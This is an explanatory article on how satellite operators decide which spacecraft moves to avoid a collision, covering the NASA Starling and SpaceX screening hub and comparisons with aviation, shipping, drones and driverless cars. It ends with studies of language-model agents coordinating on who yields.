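As of 2023, a Starlink satellite in its working orbit typically maneuvered within about five hours of choosing a plan, or within about an hour if it was climbing or descending. The military compares operators' planned paths only every eight hours. Suppose it screens them at midnight and 08:00. A Starlink satellite chooses a maneuver at 01:00 and fires its thruster at 06:00, while a Starling satellite chooses one at 02:00 and fires at 06:30. Each plan assumes that the other satellite will stay on its current path, and the 08:00 screening comes too late to warn either of them.

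An agreement that Starlink always yields would not fix this, because Starling's maneuver might be routine orbit maintenance. Under its 2021 agreement with SpaceX, NASA gives a day's notice, which would defeat the purpose of a swarm that can react quickly. Nathan Benz, who managed the experiment, told NASA that reacting within a few hours could make new satellite observations possible. He also said that operators who can't wait sometimes make maneuvers that turn out to be unnecessary.

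### How the shared hub works

The designers used a computer on the ground, called the hub, to compare new paths as soon as they arrived. NASA's Ames Research Center built an early version from software for keeping drones apart. By 2024, Newman and Hejduk were describing the hub as SpaceX's work.

Each operator sends the hub an ephemeris for every satellite, including planned maneuvers. The hub stores the latest ephemeris for each satellite and checks each new one against the other operators'. It must send any conjunction data messages in under a minute, because some satellites have only brief contact with the ground. During a single contact, such a satellite may have to send down its plan, wait while its operator builds an ephemeris and the hub screens it, and then receive the results.

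An operator can submit a path in three ways:

| Submitted as | What it means | If the hub finds a dangerous conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The operator is only considering this path | It warns that operator alone and keeps the old path on file |
| Candidate-definitive | The operator will fly this path if it is clear | It rejects the path, keeps the old one and warns that operator alone |
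| Definitive | The operator intends to fly this path regardless | It stores the path and warns both operators |

Operators choose their own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. They can send a ranked list of candidate paths, and the hub accepts the highest-ranked one that is clear. Once the hub accepts a path, the operator has a right to that path and must follow it until the operator submits another.

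The hub also keeps a board of conjunctions that exceed either operator's maneuver threshold. Each starts out as "none", meaning neither operator has taken a position. An operator that marks it "claimed" promises to shortly submit a new path that removes the danger. An operator that marks it "refused" will not act. Its satellite may have no thrusters or a broken one, or the operator may have learned of the conjunction too late or consider the risk too low. Some operators might refuse every time and share their paths only as a courtesy, which is still useful because the other operator then knows it has to act.

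Suppose a Starling satellite and a Starlink satellite will pass each other in 30 hours, and both operators use a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

1. SpaceX submits an updated definitive path. The hub calculates a collision probability of 1 in 20,000, warns both operators and lists the conjunction as "none".
2. An hour later, NASA's software claims it. The Starlink satellite should now stay on its stored path.
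3. Starling's operator submits two possible maneuvers as candidates. The first avoids the Starlink satellite but leads toward a different one. The second is clear. Only NASA sees these results.
4. NASA submits the second maneuver as candidate-definitive. The hub accepts it and grays out the conjunction on the board.
5. Starling fires its thruster. If changes in air drag raise the risk again before the closest approach, the board marks the conjunction as needing action.

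The claim works like an email saying "We will move, please hold", but SpaceX can check the board at any time, so NASA doesn't have to wonder whether the message arrived. SpaceX can also see whether the promised path has appeared. If Starling's thruster had failed at step 2, NASA could have posted a refusal, and SpaceX would have had more than a day to respond.

A claim only partly binds the other operator. Hejduk and colleagues ask that operator to avoid changing its path, but if it changes path anyway, it may have to make a further maneuver itself.

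### Why the designers dropped first-come, first-served

For some time the designers expected everyone to use candidate-definitive paths. The hub would then store only paths without dangerous conjunctions, and anyone who wanted to change course would have to plan around the paths already stored. This seemed fair and easy to understand, and it would always make clear who had to move.

A path that is clear one day may not be clear the next. A satellite without thrusters can drift into another satellite's path, and the hub can't reject the drifting satellite's ephemeris, because that satellite will go there anyway. Solar storms also shift predictions for many satellites at once. The hub may then reject a routine update that contains no maneuver, and the operator that submitted it has to plan one.

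A first-come, first-served rule puts the burden on whoever submits next, which penalizes frequent updates. If one operator updates its paths every hour and another every eight hours, and a storm puts two of their satellites on a dangerous course at a random moment, the hourly operator will submit next about 15 times out of 16. The rule would therefore have put SpaceX at a disadvantage for updating hourly. Fixed update times would remove the incentive to delay updates, but a difference of seconds could then decide who moves.

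The designers also rejected a hub that would assign each maneuver by rule. Workable rules would have been hard to write, and the hub would have needed details about every fleet, including trade secrets and private arrangements that can change daily. For example, when many satellites are climbing through another constellation, the two operators may meet every day to divide up the maneuvers. An order could also have failed without anyone noticing if the receiving operator's ground station was down, and the hub would have had no way to enforce its orders.

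Newman and Hejduk settled on voluntary claims, which they admit can feel "underwhelming at first". Private arrangements need no programming, because the operators post the result. In place of enforcement, the hub keeps a record of every serious conjunction and what each operator did about it. They wanted this record open to everyone, perhaps on a hub in a neutral country, so that licensing authorities could check their own operators and others could complain about them.

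### How well the choice holds up

The objections to a central rulebook are persuasive, but they don't rule out a simple default like the one a law could set. At a fixed time, the hub could use catalog numbers to decide which operator moves in any conjunction still marked "none". The hub wouldn't need trade secrets or the terms of private agreements, because operators with an agreement would already have posted a claim. Without a default, two operators that each want the other to move can both leave the conjunction marked "none" until the last moment.

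The fast screening makes that standoff less dangerous. If both operators end up moving, the hub screens the second one's path against the first one's new path, so the two maneuvers are unlikely to cancel out. In the earlier payoff example, two operators that couldn't tell who should yield each expected to lose $17,300, but only $1,000 if a double maneuver was harmless. Most of the hub's safety benefit may therefore come from the screening, while claims mainly prevent unnecessary maneuvers. This assumes that both operators submit their plans before flying them and have time to change them. In the last few minutes before a shared deadline, they could still submit conflicting plans.

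Hejduk and colleagues argue that which satellite moves matters less than making sure at least one does. That is reasonable while the hub is working. If the hub fails, a second maneuver is dangerous again, and the operators have no backup rule for which satellite should move.

The audit is a weaker safeguard because it comes too late to help two operators that have both refused. It also relies on licensing authorities that may not want to discipline their own companies. The record may not show why an operator stayed at "none". It might have been waiting for the other side to give in, or its staff might not have seen the warning, as happened at SpaceX before the Aeolus encounter. A board would have let ESA claim that conjunction without waiting for an answer, and any automatic system on the other side could have read the claim.

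An outage could cause similar confusion. The designers say that if an operator's ground station goes down, changing its entry to "refused" would often let the other operator take over. But an offline operator may be unable to post the refusal, so the hub would have to detect the outage and make the change.

### The advantage of deciding last

Hejduk and colleagues admit that their system favors operators with a late decision deadline. One operator may have to commit to a maneuver 24 hours before closest approach, while another can wait until 12 hours before. By waiting, the operator with the later deadline could always leave the maneuvering to the other. They believe every possible system has this problem, and leave it to licensing authorities to write guidance on sharing the burden fairly.

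Waiting doesn't guarantee that the later operator will avoid a maneuver, though. Once the earlier operator's deadline has passed, its satellite can't move in time, so the later operator has to move or accept the danger. With the numbers in the payoff example, the earlier operator does better to let its deadline pass if it is more than 98% sure that the other will move.

Few operators would be that sure of another company's software, and OneWeb wasn't when it moved its own satellite in 2021. The later operator's advantage comes from this doubt, so it gains a little from seeming unreliable. If an open record showed that an operator had acted in time in 995 of its last 1,000 conjunctions, others could reasonably wait for it to act.

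Assigning the maneuver to the operator that acts later also reduces the number of maneuvers, because in many conjunctions the collision risk falls as closest approach nears. Suppose the collision probability drops below both thresholds between 24 and 12 hours before closest approach in half of all listed conjunctions. For every 100 conjunctions, the earlier operators would make 100 maneuvers if they always moved, while the later operators would make 50. But the arrangement with the fewest maneuvers makes the same operators yield every time.

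The board's three positions don't suit this arrangement well. An operator that makes a claim promises a new path shortly, so it can't use a claim to say, "We will decide at 12 hours and move if we still need to." A fourth position with a stated decision time, like CASCADE's separate decision deadline, would let the earlier operator stand down with less doubt.

### What Starling flew

NASA planned to run the experiment from January to September 2024. One of the four satellites, nicknamed "Blinky", needed such frequent software reboots that the start slipped to May and the end to December. The first couple of months were for installing the software and testing the flow of data.

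Before the flight, Newman and Hejduk listed three measures of success. The hub had to return results in under a minute, and the software on the satellites had to identify nearly all serious conjunctions and plan maneuvers for nearly all of those. "Nearly all" was enough because a conjunction usually appears in predictions a week ahead, so the software gets several chances to catch it.

NASA reported the main result in March 2025. Starling, rather than the Starlink satellite as usual, accepted responsibility for a conjunction between the two through the screening service, then planned and carried out the maneuver by itself.

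The published accounts differ on what Starling avoided. NASA's 2025 article says the maneuver resolved a close approach. *What is Starling*, which NASA revised in March 2026, calls it a "conjunction simulation test". Both could describe a real but harmless pass that the software treated as dangerous, because the plan was to lower the threshold for action far below the usual level to provide enough conjunctions for practice. The number of maneuvers is also unclear. NASA describes one, while SpaceNews' *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* refers to "maneuvers".

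Neither NASA account gives the number of conjunctions the hub handled, how often it failed, or how the system scored on the three measures. One successful maneuver shows that the parts can work together, but it is almost no evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that such a system fails in fewer than 1% of conjunctions, engineers would need about 300 successes in a row.

Under the plan, people also monitored the automatic system and could switch it off. They were to manually handle any conjunction with a collision probability above the usual thresholds of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. These precautions were sensible for a first flight, but they meant that nobody was relying on the system to prevent a likely collision.

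The partners' cooperation is a greater limitation on what the experiment shows about who yields. NASA and SpaceX designed the procedure together over several years, and neither had much to gain by making the other move. In the reported maneuver, Starling offered to move at the start. NASA doesn't describe any case in which both sides wanted to stay on course, both claimed the maneuver at once, or one refused to move and the other had to do so instead. It also doesn't say whether the Starlink satellite's own avoidance system was on and had to respect Starling's claim, which would have been the harder part of the test.

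The experiment used flight software from two companies. SpaceX wrote Starlink's and Emergent supplied Starling's, and the satellites coordinated through agreed messages without either system needing access to the other's code. The systems were not fully independent, however, because Starling's team gave its satellites an onboard list of nearby objects for the experiment, built from conjunction data messages in the same way as Starlink's. The experiment shows that two developers can make their systems cooperate when they agree on an interface beforehand, but it didn't test systems without such an agreement.

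Roger Hunter, the NASA program manager responsible for Starling, told SpaceNews that the experiment was the first demonstration of collaborative traffic management between two different types of spacecraft. The extended mission was due to end in December 2026.

### From the experiment to SpaceX's platform

SpaceX kept the screening system running after the experiment and turned it into a free service. According to SpaceX, more than a dozen operators were using a closed test version by January 2026. The service typically returns results within a minute, which appears to meet the first of the experiment's three targets.

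SpaceX's *Trajectories* describes two kinds of submission to the platform instead of three. A "definitive" path is the one an operator intends to fly, and every user can see it. A "hypothetical" path works like a candidate, visible only to the operator that submitted it. The platform has no equivalent of candidate-definitive, which checked a path and registered it in one step. An operator now has to test a path as hypothetical and then submit it again as definitive, and another operator's new plan could arrive in between. The platform screens the definitive path too, so both operators would learn of any resulting conflict quickly.

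It is less clear whether claims and refusals are still available. NASA's 2025 article says operators can accept responsibility through the service. SpaceX's *Conjunction Events* describes how the platform groups warnings about the same encounter but doesn't mention claims. An operator can partly indicate its intentions in the path file. One of SpaceX's sample files lists a planned burn of about 16 minutes by a Starlink satellite and marks its purpose as collision avoidance.

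Operators that share their satellites' paths also receive warnings from Stargaze, the tracking system that detected the unannounced maneuver in late 2025. Stargaze records about 30 million passages of objects a day, but it doesn't track every object in the public radar catalogs. SpaceX acknowledges that operators' own files are the best source of satellite paths. A speaker in isstracker.pl's *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system* explained that this is because no measurement can reveal an operator's planned maneuvers.

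Making the warnings conditional on sharing rewards operators for providing the information that tracking can't supply. Software can easily enforce this condition, since the platform only has to check whether a file has arrived. But withholding warnings from an operator that refuses to share also makes its neighbors less safe, because a warning might have stopped it from steering into one of them. The excluded operator can still download Starlink's public ephemerides and rely on Starlink to dodge.

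The platform also accepts path files that cover as little as 42 seconds, although SpaceX recommends several days. Operators don't have to include a covariance, and without one the platform doesn't calculate a collision probability. Two operators could then both see a close approach without knowing whether the probability exceeds either one's threshold. SpaceX uploads seven days of predictions for each Starlink satellite, compared with 72 hours in its public files.

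The platform can also show several risk estimates for the same encounter, some from operators' files and some from Stargaze. This lets operators see disagreements early, but they still have to decide which estimate to act on. An operator can see Stargaze's warnings about the paths it submitted but can't inspect the tracks behind them, so it would have trouble finding out why Stargaze's estimate differs from its own.

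### When one of the parties runs the service

SpaceX has good reasons to run such a service well. It has the most satellites to lose, it can afford to offer the service for free, and its fleet is involved in many of the conjunctions that other operators need to resolve. NASA helped design the system, and the Commerce Department worked with SpaceX to assess it.

Still, SpaceX is a party to many of the disputes that its own platform, Stargaze, would record. Its competitors have to send it their plans, and it can change the access rules, the message formats or how much detail users see. *What SpaceX's Stargaze Signals for the Future of Orbital Governance*, by Patton (2026), warns that Stargaze could become the default system for tracking objects in low orbit and put critical safety infrastructure under one company's control.

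The risk differs between the platform's functions. Any user can download two operators' definitive paths and repeat the screening, so SpaceX would find it hard to hide or invent a conjunction between them. Users can't check Stargaze's tracks in the same way. A record of who claimed, refused or waited would be more sensitive still, because SpaceX would be keeping the evidence about its own conduct. SpaceX's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* limits use of the programming interface to satellite operators, so access is narrower than in the public record that Newman and Hejduk described in 2024. Having several licensing authorities automatically keep copies would remove much of this concern at little cost.

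Some operators won't join in any case. The Chinese and Russian operators that already withhold their satellites' paths from the US military's service have little reason to send them to an American company. Starlink's satellites still have to treat those operators' satellites as unpredictable in a conjunction.

### The government alternative

Hejduk and colleagues expected the lessons from Starling to be used in TraCSS, the Commerce Department's traffic coordination system. Newman and Hejduk wrote that if the department adopted the same approach, it could replace SpaceX as the hub. The department would have no satellites of its own in most disputes, although the US government as a whole operates many.

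TraCSS began sending warnings to test users in September 2024. In May 2025 it added screening on request and a way to submit many paths at once, which large constellations need, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Implements Program Increment 1.2* (2025). SpaceX later joined as the tenth test user, after competitors including Eutelsat OneWeb and Telesat. At the time, the office planned a full release for January 2026, according to *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*.

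TraCSS's funding has been less secure than its technology. In March 2026 Patton said US civil traffic management might be defunded just as SpaceX was expanding its own service. If TraCSS were defunded, operators that had relied on it might have to choose between SpaceX's platform and slower military screening. Keeping both TraCSS and SpaceX's platform would give operators a second assessment of each conjunction and a backup during outages. The backup would be useful in practice, since SpaceX's list of recent avoidance failures includes three caused by an outage of the warning service.

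A second system helps with screening, but it can make claims less reliable. Suppose operator A claims a conjunction on SpaceX's platform while operator B watches only Satcat. B won't see the claim unless the two services exchange data. The services also differ in how they classify an automated satellite whose operator has posted nothing. The experiment's board counted it as "none", while the rules in Satcat's *Operator Coordination* count it as "assumed to mitigate". If A's satellite is automated and A has posted nothing, B could stand down because Satcat shows A as responsible, while A is still waiting for B to say what it will do.

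*Architecture of a Distributed Space Traffic Coordination System* proposes a network of platforms that work together. Kebschull, Stradomski and Lubián-Arenillas, who wrote it, work for OKAPI:Orbits, the German company that helped develop CASCADE. A network would let operators avoid depending on SpaceX or any one government. The platforms would need a common file format, shared definitions of each status, and a rule for what to do if two of them record different claims.

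### Coordinating by direct link

Operators could also do without a hub, so that no single company or agency would control the exchange. Hejduk and colleagues considered having each operator send its paths to all the others and do its own screening, but decided that this would duplicate too much work. Ten operators would send 90 sets of files in each round of updates, compared with ten if they used a single hub.

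The satellites themselves could exchange plans by radio. Starling's four satellites already form their own network in space, and when one lost its radio link to the ground, the team reached it through another satellite in the swarm. Before the Starlink experiment, their software could already calculate collision probabilities and plan avoidance maneuvers for nearby satellites that shared their positions and uncertainties. NASA reports that in later tests, the swarm combined cameras that can spot other objects with software that plans maneuvers around them.

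Those satellites belong to one operator and fly close together with compatible radios, whereas satellites from different operators usually meet at high speed. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, two satellites approaching head-on come into each other's line of sight only about six minutes before they meet, which is too late for most thrusters to help. But if their orbits are nearly the same height, they also passed near each other half a revolution earlier, about 48 minutes before, and on previous revolutions. They could use one of those earlier passes to exchange plans hours ahead.

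Direct communication between satellites would require common radios, a shared message format and a way to confirm who sent each message. Each satellite would also keep its own record, whereas the hub keeps a single one. If the link breaks during an exchange, one satellite may record that it has accepted responsibility while the other never receives the message. If both then claim the maneuver, they need a tie-breaker already in their software, such as the catalog number, or another 48 minutes to resolve the conflict.

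## Comparison with aircraft, ships, drones and road vehicles

Collision-avoidance units on large airliners already exchange messages, choose compatible maneuvers and break ties with a fixed number, all within seconds. Two satellites with a direct radio link would have to do the same. Ships, delivery drones and cars rely on other combinations of shared rules, equipment and authority.

### How two airliners choose opposite directions

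Airliners use a last-resort system called TCAS II, which works independently of air traffic control. Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in a 2011 booklet that the unit estimates the time left before closest approach by dividing the distance to the other aircraft by the closing speed. If time is short, the unit first warns the pilots of nearby traffic. It may then order them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. This order usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organization.

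Suppose aircraft A and B are approaching each other at the same height:

1. A's unit detects the danger first. It has no message from B, so it picks the direction that best suits the geometry, say a climb.
2. A's unit tells B's unit not to pass above A, and repeats this at least once a second.
3. B's unit detects the danger, finds the message and orders a descent.
4. B's unit sends A the matching restriction.

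Occasionally the collision-avoidance units on two aircraft detect the danger at the same moment and both order a climb. Each transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the unit with the higher address reverses its order. The other unit may not reverse its order to resolve this conflict.

EUROCONTROL says that calling this "coordination" may mislead, because each unit makes only "a straightforward announcement of intent". The receiving unit doesn't reply. An operator's offer to move its satellite also needs no answer.

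The exchange determines which direction each aircraft would take, but not which aircraft moves. Often only one aircraft receives an order, but if both do, their maneuvers both increase the separation. In the earlier payoff example, coordinating only the directions gave operators most of the safety that a rule about who moves would provide.

The exchange also avoids a weakness of the geometric rules tested in simulations, which can send both satellites up when their data conflict. In aviation, the second unit takes the opposite direction to the first, regardless of its own data, except that it can overrule a choice that would make the aircraft cross each other's altitude.

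### What the aviation standard adds

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, engineers tried to build collision-avoidance systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA, these designs failed partly because the two aircraft had to make compatible maneuvers, which required a reliable link between them.

A standard link is useful only if most aircraft carry it. After an airliner and a private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required TCAS II on larger passenger aircraft, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. The European Union (2025) requires an up-to-date unit on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at takeoff or may carry more than 19 passengers, but it exempts unmanned aircraft.

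Units can coordinate without running identical software. TCAS II can coordinate with ACAS Xa, a newer system that issues different orders in some situations. The two systems need only a common message and tie-breaker, which is a much easier condition to meet than the matching program text in Tennenholtz's version of program equilibrium.

Safety studies cited by the FAA found that TCAS II would cut near-collisions by more than 90%, though it would also cause a few. It gives no protection against aircraft without a working transponder.

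### Überlingen, 2002

On July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. They were flying at about 36,000 feet under the same controller in Zurich. Both had working collision-avoidance units, which had selected opposite vertical directions. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives a second-by-second account.

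| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unit warns of traffic | Unit warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | Unit orders a descent, and the crew obeys | Unit orders a climb as the crew starts to descend |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | Unit orders a faster descent | |
| 13 | Crew reports its descent to the controller | |
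| 8 | | Unit orders a faster climb |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the unit was calling for a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller didn't know about either unit's order when he repeated his instruction. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, but it was approaching from the left.

The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed their collision-avoidance units. The controller expected the Boeing to stay at 36,000 feet. If it had, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, since the collision happened at 34,890 feet. If the Tupolev had climbed, it would have passed above the descending Boeing. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed its unit, so both aircraft descended.

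Besides the Tupolev crew's choice, the investigators blamed the controller, who noticed the conflict too late, and the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years let one controller work alone on quiet nights while the other rested. They also found the international and national rules on using the collision-avoidance units "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal quotes them as saying that the only procedure the system allows after it issues an order is to follow it.

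Pilots must now follow the orders of the onboard collision-avoidance unit even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Some countries also send these orders to controllers' screens automatically, so that controllers don't have to wait for a busy crew to report them.

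The collision also showed that announcing intentions can fail when an aircraft does not do what its unit announced. The Tupolev's unit had announced a climb, so the Boeing's unit kept ordering a descent even though the Tupolev was descending into the same airspace. The software of the time could reverse an order, but it handled such cases poorly. A version published in 2008 detects when two aircraft are close in height and moving the same way because one is not following its order, and can then reverse the other aircraft's order.

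Clear rules and mandatory equipment don't guarantee compliance. In a EUROCONTROL study of radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found that pilots often didn't follow the collision-avoidance unit's orders correctly. Some aircraft flew there daily with the unit out of service or set to give only warnings.

Satellite operators could face the same conflict between two sources of instructions. A satellite's software might commit it to a maneuver on one platform while its operator agrees by email that the other satellite will move. Operators would need to decide beforehand which takes precedence, and anyone who overrides the software would need to tell the other operator.

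### Give-way and stand-on ships

On the open ocean, ships' crews have no controller and decide for themselves how to avoid a collision, under a 1972 treaty called the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea. By 2023 the treaty had 164 member states, whose ships made up nearly 99% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to Dickey, a policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit.

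Frandsen points out that the regulations assign each ship a duty and avoid the term "right-of-way". The give-way ship must keep clear, and the stand-on ship must keep its course and speed so that the other can predict where it will be. NASA accepted a duty similar to the stand-on ship's in its agreement with SpaceX.

When two powered ships cross, the one with the other on its right gives way. When ships are of different types, the more maneuverable one usually gives way. A powered ship gives way to a sailing ship, both give way to a ship that is fishing, and all three give way to a ship that has lost the ability to maneuver.

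Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship may act once it becomes clear that the give-way ship is not taking proper action, and it must act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can't avoid a collision alone.

A backup duty creates a risk that both ships will maneuver. Rule 17 reduces the danger by limiting which way the stand-on ship turns if it acts early. When two powered ships are crossing, it should avoid turning left for a ship on its left, because the give-way ship will usually turn right and a left turn could bring the two together. The Space Safety Coalition's table for satellites specifies which satellite should maneuver, but not in which direction.

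### Which maritime rules fit orbit

In December 2023, Dickey examined which maritime regulations could work in orbit. Ranking satellites by how well they can maneuver does transfer, and operators have already adopted the idea, but rules based on wind or on the angle between two ships on a flat sea do not. Proposals that protect satellites already working in their mission orbits roughly resemble the priority given to fishing ships.

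The backup duty is one of the more useful ideas, but Dickey found that the space community had hardly explored it. Dickey suggests setting a deadline before closest approach. If the first satellite has not started to move by then, the second must. SpaceX's handover of responsibility from a crossing satellite to Starlink follows similar logic.

For example, suppose satellite A has to move, but the duty passes to satellite B if A has not published a new path by 18 hours before closest approach. B can then plan its maneuver on the basis that A has missed its turn. The rule would also have to forbid A from moving after the handover. Otherwise A's operator might discover its mistake an hour later and start a maneuver while B is planning its own.

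B's operator also needs to know whether A has acted. A ship's crew can watch the other ship turn, but a satellite operator may have to wait for new tracking data or an updated ephemeris. The handover therefore works only if A is required to publish its plan, so that B's operator knows how to interpret a missing one.

The maritime test for danger is harder to transfer. Under the regulations, crews must consider visibility, traffic and the ships' ability to maneuver, rather than follow a fixed safe distance or speed. If there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, Rule 7 states that "such risk shall be deemed to exist." Dickey argues that judging risk by conditions suits orbit better than setting a minimum distance, because satellites on opposite sides of Earth may be minutes from colliding, while two that are close together may never collide.

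Operators could not apply Rule 7 literally in orbit, because almost every conjunction involves some doubt. They need to agree on a collision probability at which the duty to yield begins. Frandsen cites a 1976 review by John Kemp that supports this. Kemp concluded from two centuries of maritime collision regulations that rules requiring particular maneuvers are dangerous unless the ships communicate or have objective criteria for when the rules apply.

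Ships can signal a turn with a whistle, using one short blast for right and two for left. Dickey found communication among the hardest parts to adapt to space, since satellites with different operators don't normally communicate directly. The proposed substitutes include a shared contact list, a duty to reply and a public place to post plans when direct contact fails. The satellite company Intelsat did something similar in 2015, when it published its planned maneuvers online after failing to resolve its concerns about a Russian satellite that had come close to its own.

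Dickey also suggests encouraging operators to fit satellites with transponders, like those that ships above a certain size must carry. The maritime requirement works even though warships are exempt, so an orbital version could exempt military satellites. But operators can't practically add transponders after launch, and a device that reports only current position would not reveal a satellite's next maneuver.

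### Delivery drones

Competing delivery companies in the United States settle most conflicts between their drones before takeoff. Their planning software follows a common standard, F3548, from the standards organization ASTM. The software describes each flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time, and then does the following:

1. It asks a shared directory which other companies have plans in the area.
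2. It requests the details from those companies' software.
3. If its flight overlaps an accepted plan with the same or higher priority, it changes the route or the time.
4. It registers the plan. The directory accepts the plan only if the software proves that it has seen the latest version of every nearby plan.

The last step prevents two companies from both booking the same airspace after each has checked that it is empty. SpaceX's platform for satellites lacks this protection because testing a path and registering it are separate steps.

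A flight with higher priority, such as an emergency flight, can displace an ordinary delivery. If two ordinary deliveries conflict, the company that registered its plan first keeps it. Neither company has to know why the other wants the airspace or how its drones work.

In July 2024, US regulators authorized two competitors, Wing and Zipline, to fly in the same airspace around Dallas using this kind of coordination, without ground observers watching the drones. The approval is good evidence that rival companies can share such a system when a regulator makes permission to fly depend on it. It isn't evidence of how often their plans conflict or the software fails. The system also can't keep a drone clear of an aircraft that has filed no plan.

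First-come, first-served works better for drones than it would for satellites, because a drone whose plan conflicts with another's can wait on the ground for a few minutes. A satellite is already moving and can drift into a reserved path, which is why the designers of the Starling experiment gave up a similar rule.

### Driverless cars and delivery robots

Two driverless cars from different companies can usually get through a junction without exchanging messages. Both companies program their cars to follow the same traffic laws, and each car's sensors can detect the other car and the traffic lights. Either car can also stop, so if both yield, they lose a few seconds, whereas two satellites that both yield may steer into each other.

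There is little public evidence on conflicts between different companies' machines. In late December 2024, a Waymo driverless taxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot that was trying to get onto the sidewalk. TechCrunch reported that a person was supervising the robot remotely, so the collision is weak evidence of how two autonomous machines settle who goes first.

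Crash reports would also miss many failures to agree on who yields. For example, two cars that each wait for the other might block a street without touching. D'Amico and colleagues suggest that collision-avoidance methods for driverless cars could become a model for autonomous spacecraft. Methods for detecting obstacles may carry over, but methods that rely on stopping will not.

### How orbit differs

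| | Warning time | Mandatory equipment | Ability to see the other party | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft** | 15–35 seconds for an order to maneuver | Collision-avoidance units on larger aircraft | Transponders, radar and pilots' eyes | National regulators applying international standards |
| **Ships** | Minutes | Transponders above a certain size | Lookouts, radar and transponders | States applying a treaty |
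| **Delivery drones** | Before takeoff | Shared planning software where approval depends on it | Other companies' filed plans | Regulator can withdraw permission to fly |
| **Road vehicles** | Seconds | No common system for negotiating between cars | Drivers' eyes or sensors | National and local traffic law |
| **Satellites** | Days, with many maneuvers decided hours ahead | No common coordination device | Ground tracking and shared ephemerides | National licensing, with little checking after launch |

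The long warning time should make coordination easier in orbit. Operators can discuss a conjunction, have the new path screened and still have time for a backup plan. An aircraft's collision-avoidance unit has no time for these steps, so it sends its chosen direction to the other aircraft's unit, which is expected to comply.

But a warning days ahead is also uncertain. D'Amico and colleagues put typical position uncertainty at 10 to 50 meters for aircraft and 5 to 20 meters for ships. For satellites it can be below 10 meters with precise tracking, while for debris it is 1 to 10 kilometers. This difference weakens the comparison most. Two ships' crews can usually agree that they are on a collision course, but two satellite operators may not, and then a rule about who yields may never take effect.

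False alarms also have different consequences for aircraft and satellites. EUROCONTROL reports that in more than two-thirds of cases in Europe, the aircraft still had normal separation when the unit issued its order. Airlines can tolerate this because the pilot usually has to change height by only a few hundred feet and can then return to course. A satellite has a limited supply of fuel, so its operator has more reason to dispute whether a maneuver is necessary.

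The lack of mandatory equipment is a weaker objection, because governments could require it. Satellites already in orbit can't take new hardware, but their operators can exchange standard messages through ground computers. Aviation suggests that such a standard would need a short statement of intent, a duty to act compatibly with it and a tie-breaker for simultaneous claims. The Starling experiment included a statement of intent, and its team asked for a duty to act compatibly with it.

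Enforcement is harder to copy. US satellite licenses set conditions, but D'Amico and colleagues find little follow-through after launch. Dickey notes that, apart from rules on radio frequencies, diplomats have produced no new space treaty with more than 20 signatories in nearly 50 years.

The sea is a closer legal match for space than the air is, because no state controls the high seas or outer space. Seafaring nations treated earlier versions of the collision regulations as customary law before they adopted the 1972 treaty. Also in 1972, despite the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their navies should behave when they met. Rivals can therefore adopt a common convention without a common authority. Dickey warns, however, that if separate groups of countries each write their own rules for orbit, the competing rules could be worse than none. At Überlingen, two aircraft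 collided because their crews followed different sets of instructions, though either set would have worked if both crews had followed it.

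## Experiments on AI agents that must settle who gives way

A video from July 2024 shows two Waymo driverless cars stuck at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other. Waiting works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars with the same software can both keep waiting. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) turns this scene into a test for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to swap places. Each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move left, move right or stay. The middle fits only one agent, so if both try to enter it, or both wait, neither advances and they lose a turn.

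The tunnel is one of nine simple tasks in the study. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each playing with a copy of itself, failed often in seven of them.

Many experiments of this kind pair a model only with copies of itself. Their results can overstate or understate how well different models would coordinate, because copies share habits. Shared habits help when both agents need to do the same thing and hurt when one has to go and the other has to wait.

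### Copies of one model agreeing on a word

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models form conventions without being told to. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24 copies of one model. Each picked a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five games and wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

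Every group settled on a single letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the fifteenth round, and groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups as large as 200 also reached agreement.

In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. This works because the agents keep meeting new partners. If two agents that had just failed to match met again, both would switch and fail again. Similarly, if two satellite operators with this habit both moved in one conjunction, both would hold course in their next one.

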